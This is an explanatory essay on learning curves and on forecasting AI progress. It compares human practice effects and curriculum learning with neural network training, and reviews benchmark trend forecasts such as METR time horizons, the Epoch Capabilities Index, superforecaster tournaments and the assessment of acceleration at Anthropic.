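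In one modelled task, a person faces ten lights and ten buttons and presses the buttons for the lights that are on. The lights can form 1,023 combinations. One set of human data covers 76,725 trials, enough to go through every combination 75 times, and the response times follow a power law throughout.

Rosenbloom and Newell's explanation is that people store patterns they have met before as single units, or chunks. A chunk for a pair of neighbouring lights soon saves time because the pair comes up often. Later chunks are larger and help less often, since a particular set of eight lights, for example, rarely comes up. Their program needs 13 cycles for each trial plus 31 for each pattern it handles, so five lights take 168 cycles when handled separately and 44 when stored as one chunk.

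A simulation of 72,633 trials produced a power law, but only after the researchers slowed the learning by letting the program form a chunk at just 1% of opportunities. If it had formed one at every opportunity, it would have learned the whole task in three or four passes through the combinations.

The formula also lets the time fall towards zero, but the program can never need fewer than 44 cycles, so the power law has to fail eventually. The law describes speed, and people keep getting faster long after they have stopped making mistakes. A language model takes just as long to produce a token after training as before, and its learning curves show loss or accuracy, so a law about response times doesn't apply to them directly.

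### Averages and individual learners

Suppose three people practise a puzzle. Each starts at 30 seconds and can never get below 10. The fast learner halves the distance to 10 seconds every session, the medium learner every 4 sessions and the slow learner every 16. All three follow exponential curves, with these times in seconds:

| Sessions | Fast | Medium | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
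| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 |

On an exponential curve, each halving of the remaining distance takes the same amount of practice. The average of the fast and slow learners takes about 3.5 sessions to halve its distance to 10 seconds, 8 more to halve it again, and 12 more to halve it a third time. The average slows down because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain, and the later improvement comes mostly from the slow learner. A power law slows down in a similar way.

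With many learners, the average can be an exact power law. If their rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard family of skewed distributions), the average distance to the ceiling after x sessions is

starting distance × (1 + x/θ)^(−b)

where b and θ describe how the rates are spread. Nobody in the group follows this curve.

The difference matters most when estimating the ceiling. A power law fitted to the averages at 8, 16 and 32 sessions has a ceiling of 4.6 seconds, although none of the three people can get below 10. An exponential fitted to the same points has a ceiling of 11.0 seconds. The true remaining gain after session 32 is 1.7 seconds, but the power law predicts 7.1 and the exponential predicts 0.7. As in the earlier three-point example, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of formula. Both formulas are wrong here because the averages combine different learners.

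Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that averaging data across people had misled psychologists. They reanalysed 40 data sets covering 475 people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory in the sense of balance, reports that an exponential described more than 80% of those individual cases better than a power law did. The study found the same effect in its own data. The power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 data points together.

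*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) supports an exponential curve with an initial delay in most of the experimental tasks it examined. Someone who saw only the delay might conclude that the learner wasn't going to improve. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined together described individuals better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. At the joins, performance typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect if people sometimes switch to a better strategy.

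Heathcote's finding is good evidence against using a group's average curve to predict one person's progress. It is weaker evidence that individual learning curves are always exponential, because a curve with a delay or a change of strategy isn't a simple exponential.

### Smooth curves built from sudden gains

A training curve usually comes from one network, so it doesn't average over learners. But a smooth average loss can still hide sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that smooth scaling laws result from adding up many sudden gains.

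"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network's ability consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. If the share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the network learns the most common skills first, then the loss it could still remove after learning n skills is the sum of the contributions from all the rarer ones. That sum is approximately proportional to n^(−α), so the total follows a power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

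The same reasoning gives a law for data. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, a skill that is a quarter as common takes four times as much text. The number of skills learned from D tokens is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the distance to the ceiling is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 1, for example, four times as much text doubles the number of skills and halves the distance to the ceiling.

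Michaud and colleagues showed this on artificial tasks designed to have the right frequencies. The network learned each task abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence for real text is weaker because nobody has a list of the skills. The sudden drops that Chang and colleagues saw in the loss on individual tokens fit the proposal, but they don't show that the frequencies follow a power law.

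Like chunking, the proposal explains diminishing returns by the growing rarity of what is left to learn. It differs from the averaging of human learners, where a group's power law may describe none of its members. The difference matters to forecasters because a network's average loss does follow its curve, and should continue to do so as long as rarer skills keep appearing in the text at the same rate.

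The average loss can't be used to forecast when a model will learn a particular skill, because that requires knowing how rarely the skill is needed. If a model learns one skill after 2 billion tokens, this account implies that a skill needed a hundred times less often will take about 200 billion.

### The gap in the amount of data

People seem to be far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning that they need far less data to become competent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, for roughly 15 waking hours a day, would take in about 200 million words by age 18. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

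If one word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel's "close to a million fold" is therefore near the upper end of his range. Marin's run of 18 trillion tokens is about 90,000 times a person's total.

These ratios compare how much data people and models take in, not how much each would need to reach the same level. A leading model has learned about law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old has. This breadth accounts for part of the gap. Patel replies that models also need a great deal of data to learn narrow skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world.

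Patel rejects some people's claim that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for humans, because the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. He thinks evolution found something more like good hyperparameters and learning goals. The genome is too small to store everything a brain later knows, but its size doesn't show how much a well-designed brain reduces the learning needed, and a short set of instructions for building one could reduce it a lot.

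Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that including these would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio for Marin's run falls from 90,000 to 180. He replies that blind and deaf people get much less of this input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see, so his reply shows that people can do without one particular sense but not how much the senses contribute together.

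The gap might also exist because models are smaller than brains, since larger models learn more from each token. Patel compares roughly 5 trillion parameters with 100 trillion synapses, and uses Hoffmann's scaling law to argue that size can't be the whole explanation. When compute is divided in the best way, the loss due to limited model size is β/α times the loss due to limited data. An infinitely large model would lose the first term entirely, so it could reach the same total loss with less data, by a factor of

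(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with Hoffmann's published constants and 7 with those from the later re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues. Neither comes close to 90,000. The exact factor is uncertain because the calculation extends the formula to huge models trained on little text, far outside the runs that researchers used to fit it. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect larger models alone to close the gap.

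### Choosing, repeating, forgetting and copying

A violinist who keeps missing one passage can choose to practise it. In pretraining, the developer usually chooses the data mixture, and the model keeps seeing examples of what it already predicts well simply because they are common. Reinforcement learning concentrates on problems the model sometimes solves. A student who can't solve a problem can ask a teacher to break it into easier steps, but a model gets this help only if the developer has arranged it.

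Models can also repeat a problem far more often than people do. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A forecast for reinforcement learning therefore has to include the number of attempts as well as the number of problems. In large pretraining runs, by contrast, the model sees most of its text about once.

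People forget with time, so a musician who takes a year off comes back worse. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a gap between training sessions does no damage. But a network can lose abilities when further training on something else alters the parameters those abilities depend on. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the Gemma model's scores on all 14 other benchmarks.

People also get tired during practice, which can flatten their learning curve before they reach their limit. Someone who scores 70 at the end of a four-hour session might score 75 the next morning without further practice. Networks don't tire, so a flat stretch in a training log needs another explanation, such as the learning rate, the data or the reward.

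The biggest practical difference may be that models can be copied. Every new surgeon has to repeat years of practice, but a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies. Patel uses this to explain why inefficient training can still be worth the cost. If a model that cost $20 million to train handles a billion sessions, the training costs 2 cents per session. It may therefore be worth paying to give a model more practice than a human could fit into a career, so a model's learning curve can extend further than a human's.

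### People and networks on the same curriculum

People and networks can behave very similarly when they learn the same task from the same examples. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The wings, bodies and antennae each came in two kinds, which made eight different bugs. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

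Everyone saw 240 bugs in five blocks and was told after each answer whether it was right. For one group, the exceptions became gradually more common, from none in the first block to half in the last. A second group had the reverse order, and for a third the exceptions made up a quarter of every block. Each person had a matching network with 32 hidden units, trained on the same sequence.

The researchers then worked out which strategy best explained each learner's answers in a final test:

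| | Exceptions increase | Same mix throughout | Exceptions decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who learned the rule and the exceptions | 65% | 44% | 19% |
| Networks that did | 51% | 41% | 29% |
| People who used only the rule | 22% | 30% | 57% |
| Networks that did | 19% | 40% | 58% |

The order of the examples had the same kind of effect on people and networks, though the effect on the networks was smaller. Both also began by applying the simple rule to every bug. With the constant mix, people were right about only 44% of the exceptions in the first block, which is worse than guessing. The networks' accuracy on the exceptions also fell below chance before it recovered. Extrapolating either early curve would have given a forecast in the wrong direction.

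Some of the similarity arises because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of careless errors to match people's average accuracy. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually doesn't depend much on those choices, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that they tried. But the benefit was smaller in the networks than in people. The networks' accuracy on exceptions rose by 7 points and their accuracy on the other bugs fell by 2, whereas people improved on both. The 2-point loss disappeared after one more block with the ordinary mix, so it probably came from training on so many exceptions at the end.

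A second experiment with 1,027 people tested the effect of prior knowledge. Before the main task, some people learned to sort other bugs by a single feature, and the rest learned a rule that combined two. A gradual introduction of exceptions raised the share who mastered the main task from 42% to 79% among people who had learned the single-feature rule, and from 51% to 73% among the rest. The networks showed a similar pattern. Rubruck and colleagues think a network that has learned to ignore a feature hardly responds to it, so the gradient does little to make the network use it again. When they froze the networks' internal features, earlier training no longer changed the benefit of introducing exceptions gradually.

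Prior knowledge can slow later learning as well as speed it up, which may partly explain why models with the same starting score can gain very different amounts from the same training.

The networks in the first experiment needed no more examples than the people did, so gradient descent isn't always tens of thousands of times less efficient than people. But the problem was tiny, and the networks received the three relevant features as numbers, while people had to pick them out of a picture.

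### Learning in the weights and learning in context

Someone who starts a new job gets better at it over months. A model can improve in two ways. Training makes lasting changes to its weights, or parameters. Within a session, the weights stay fixed, and the model improves by using the instructions, past attempts and feedback in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This in-context learning resembles practice on the job, but it is lost when the session ends unless someone saves notes for the next one.

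In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel discusses whether a long context window could replace further training. Employees often need six months to become useful, and some people hope a model could hold that much experience in its context. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of work, or about a thousand hours, comes to about 2 million words, not counting anything the employee sees. Patel doubts that ever-longer contexts are enough. The memory a model needs grows with everything it has read, whereas people compress what they learn, and he thinks compression helps them apply it to new situations. He would like models to learn permanently from their work with users.

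*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with human practice in the game Twenty Questions. The player asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word from a list of 157, and scores more for finding it sooner. A player who could always halve the remaining words would need at most eight questions. Eight students played 20 rounds each. The models played up to 50 rounds, using their results to update a written strategy as they went.

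All eight students finished with a higher average score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three models tested. Some came close to the score for perfect halving, and students often improved noticeably after a single game. Claude improved most in its first five rounds, and its advantage over a version without experience then shrank. GPT-4o improved little, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after five rounds.

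The plotted scores are averages over all rounds so far, so they understate how well a player who improves late is playing. For example, a player who scores 0.25 in each of the first ten rounds and 0.35 in each of the next ten ends with an average of 0.30.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the models a strategy written by a person. GPT-4o's score rose by 12% with this strategy and by 6% with one it had written itself after five games. GPT-4o could use good advice, so at least part of its weakness was in drawing lessons from its games. Claude did slightly worse with the human strategy than with none.

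The comparison with people covers only one game and eight students, and all three models in it date from 2024. Patel writes that learning within a session has clearly improved since companies began doing more reinforcement learning. The results shouldn't be used to estimate the gap between people and current models. They do show why a forecaster has to say which curve a forecast refers to, since further training could make a model learn faster within each session even if its score on the first attempt hardly changes.

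### What a forecaster can carry over

The order of learning carries over best from people to networks. Both tend to learn common patterns and simple rules before rare exceptions, which can help a forecaster interpret a plateau. In the bug task, the simple rule alone is right 75% of the time. If a model's accuracy levels off at the score a simple rule would give, it may rise again once the model learns the exceptions. It may also stay there, as it did for the 30% of people in the constant-mix group who were still using only the rule at the end.

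A forecaster can also reasonably expect diminishing returns from training, but human data can't show which formula a model's curve will follow. Psychologists still disagree about the formula for people, and most of their evidence concerns how quickly people perform a task. The warning about averages is more useful, because neither a group's average nor a model's average loss shows when a particular learner will master a particular skill.

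The amount of practice a person needs is a poor guide to how much training a network needs, because the ratio varies widely between tasks. On the figures above, a network's training data would be between 50,000 and a million times a person's experience for language, between 1,000 and 10,000 times for driving, and equal to it for the bugs. Human plateaus are also a poor guide to when a network will stop improving, since they can come from tiredness, forgetting or a lack of time, none of which limits a network in the same way.

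The human example is least informative for tasks that nobody can repeat many times. Patel points out that a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem, but can't rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. People sometimes become good at such tasks after a handful of attempts. A forecaster who predicts that further training will make a model good at them would first have to know where the model's practice will come from.

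## Predicting the next models from earlier ones

A forecast for one training run can take the recipe as given. Regulators often want a broader forecast, such as how good the best available model will be next year, regardless of who trains it or how. Between one model and the next, a developer may use more compute, better data, a new design and a longer post-training stage, and each change can affect the score.

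Forecasters usually predict the next models by plotting the performance of earlier ones against their release dates and extending the trend. The slope depends on how fast developers have been adding compute and improving their methods, and on how much those changes have helped. Anyone who extends the line assumes that both will stay the same.

### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the scores of the best models. Two go directly from the release date or the training compute to a benchmark score, using a sigmoid. The other four predict a general capability score g first and then convert it:

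g = a + b·t

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v·g)))

Here t is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and a, b, u and v are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the sigmoid to all models, because they expected weak and strong models to follow the same conversion.

They tried two measures of g. The first, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The second is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers and choose the better one.

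Suppose the best model has an Elo rating of 1300 and solves half of a benchmark, the best rating rises by 100 points a year, and v is 0.01. The forecast for next year is then 73%. If the rating rises by 200 points instead, the same sigmoid gives 88%.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. The typical (root-mean-square) errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

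| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in training techniques. But it predicts an ordinary model's score poorly. It was the worst of the four measures the researchers compared for predicting the scores of all the models, presumably because a small model can come out late and still be weak.

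The frontier errors come from very few models, and some test periods lasted only two months. There is also no last-value forecast to compare them with.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the scores of AI agents on three benchmarks. They used release date and Elo instead of training compute, because developers of the best models no longer publish it.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. With the researchers' simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made separate forecasts:

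| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The best guess was that AI systems would reach it in December 2026, but the 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, is too wide to plan around.

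SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest published scores at the turn of the year, so the forecast of 87% for the best scaffolds was about 6 points too high. The same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal agent. That agent isn't identical to the researchers' simple scaffold, but their forecast of 54% for it was clearly far too low. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores as the last values, the skill scores are about 0.67 for the best scaffolds and 0.5 for the simple one.

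The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had shrunk from 29 points to about 7. Newer models had probably learned in post-training to do much of what a good scaffold used to do, such as testing their code and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues had warned about this kind of change because nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining.

### The record of human forecasters

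People who forecast by judgement have made larger errors. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports how they did, and the skill scores follow from its figures:

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Skill score |
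|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% | 0.14 |

The superforecasters had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. They had some reason to, since the benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. Better methods arrived within a year and a half. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, solved about a third of the problems when it gave one answer to each, and half when it generated many answers and chose the most common. The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, which balanced model size and training data better than earlier models had.

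Steinhardt's own forecasts for July 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Forecasts of abilities that are harder to measure stayed poor. In a mid-2022 AI Impacts survey, experts expected AI to take years to be able to write a school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in late 2022 and checked the early results in 2025. On four questions about AI (MATH, MMLU, a reading test and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, whereas the median specialist had expected 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035.

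Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. Even with a perfect scaling law, a forecaster who used the tournament's cost estimates would have predicted too little progress.

### How much of the past to extend

Using a formula doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the forecaster has to decide which past models to include. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. Straight lines through different pairs of these models give very different forecasts for November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0:

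| Line through | Points per year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo | 4.2 | 134.0 | 20.0 too low |
| GPT-3.5 and o1 | 8.6 | 150.2 | 3.8 too low |
| GPT-4 Turbo and o1 | 21.8 | 162.3 | 8.3 too high |

Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because Epoch AI calculated the scores later. Extending a line through only two points also magnifies any noise in the scores. Using a fit to all the leading models, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before.

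Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves more carefully. The researchers fitted eight formulas to four measures of progress. The formulas ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its error on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main comparison used the error over the next six months.

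Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the growth rate.

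On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

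The two lines describe what happened in 2024 well, but a forecaster couldn't have drawn the second one before reasoning models existed. Forecasters also can't draw the line for the next change in the trend until whatever causes it exists.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark is of little use for tracking a long trend once the best models solve nearly all of it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the time the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

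METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It also noted a possible speed-up since 2024, based on only six models. Its 2026 update added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and included newer models. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

Both estimates assume exponential growth and differ mainly in the period they cover. If the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, the slower rate gives about 16 hours in November 2026 and the faster rate gives about 48 hours.

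That starting value is METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was 27 minutes, and that the upper limit for the 50% horizon was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. On a logistic curve, the two horizons imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The horizon would therefore double if the model solved 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, a difference of two tasks out of 20.

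The problem gets worse as models improve, because the 50% point moves beyond the longest tasks in the set. METR lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and considers longer values unreliable with its current tasks. To test such models properly, METR needs more tasks that take people days or weeks, and has to know how long those tasks take people.

When a model's time horizon hasn't been measured, some forecasters estimate it from another measure. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from about 12 hours to 87. An error of up to 20% in the number of doublings would put the result anywhere from 59 to 129 hours. The calculation also assumes that the two measures keep rising together in a range where nobody has measured the time horizon.

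### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that a company releases. METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about 15 interviews. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

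The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone who extended the old rate in October 2025 would have predicted just over half of the following year's gain, for a skill score of about 0.53.

The estimate depends on which models are included and how the data are analyzed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7, which rose when METR added unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models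 may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The comparison could also exaggerate the change if progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if performance on messy, hard-to-grade tasks hasn't improved as quickly. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff didn't fully agree among themselves.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence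 because people answered them quickly and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

If AI is causing most of the acceleration, better models could speed up research further, and even a forecast based on the new rate would be too low. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

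Readers can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

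The public estimate of 1.9 is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate changed. A forecaster also needs to know why it changed to judge whether the change will last, but accepting the explanation requires much more trust in METR.

### More compute at test time

Comparisons between models also depend on test-time compute, the amount of compute each model uses while working on a task. A reasoning model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of steps or running several copies of itself.

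Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models by whether this extra compute helps beyond the amounts they used in training. Let N be a level of compute per task that covers 99% of the compute spent in training. Some models stop improving at about N. Others keep improving at 10 or 1,000 times N, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He measures how well it works with a slope p:

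performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here C is the compute per task, and f is the curve fitted to performance below N. If p is 1, the model improves as the old curve predicts, and if p is 0, it has stopped improving.

Suppose two models both score 40% at N, and f rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The older model has a slope of 0 and the newer one a slope of 0.5:

| Compute per task | Older model | Newer model |
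|---|---|---|
| N | 40% | 40% |
| 10N | 40% | 45% |
| 100N | 40% | 50% |

An evaluator who tests both models at N finds no progress, while a customer who can afford 100N gets a 10-point improvement. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 were like the older model in this example, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Compute extrapolation probably works best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or cybersecurity.

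Companies don't publish N, so outsiders can't tell which part of the curve their tests cover. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because failure at the evaluator's budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one. A forecaster can at least report scores at several budgets and fit a separate trend to each. If every new model gets a larger budget than the last, a single trend line combines the gains from better models with the gains from larger budgets.

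### Wrong curves and changed inputs

When a forecast misses, the forecaster can find part of the reason by putting the inputs that developers actually used into the old formula:

error = (result − formula with actual inputs) + (formula with actual inputs − formula with expected inputs)

Suppose a law adds 10 index points for every tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster expects a tenfold increase, and so a gain of 10 points, but the developer uses 30 times as much compute and the score rises by 20. The law gives a gain of 14.8 points for the actual compute, so 4.8 points of the 10-point error come from the wrong compute forecast. The other 5.2 come from the law, which may have the wrong shape or leave out an important factor such as a better training method. These two sources of error are harder to separate when a method helps large runs more than small ones.

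This calculation is impossible when release date is the only input, because the date always turns out as expected. In that case, the forecaster has to look at how the new models differ from the old ones.

On that evidence, the MATH forecast failed mainly because the inputs changed, as Minerva had extra mathematical training and many attempts at each problem. The same is probably true of the forecast of 54% for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified. METR's seven-month doubling time also became outdated when reasoning models arrived, although an exponential still describes the newer data. If METR is correct that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, a law based on compute alone would have missed it even with the right compute figures.

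The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, apparently because the fitted curve was wrong. General progress had sped up, which on its own should have made the forecast too low. The researchers had combined results from many scaffolds and assumed a ceiling of 100%, and either choice could have made the curve too steep near the top.
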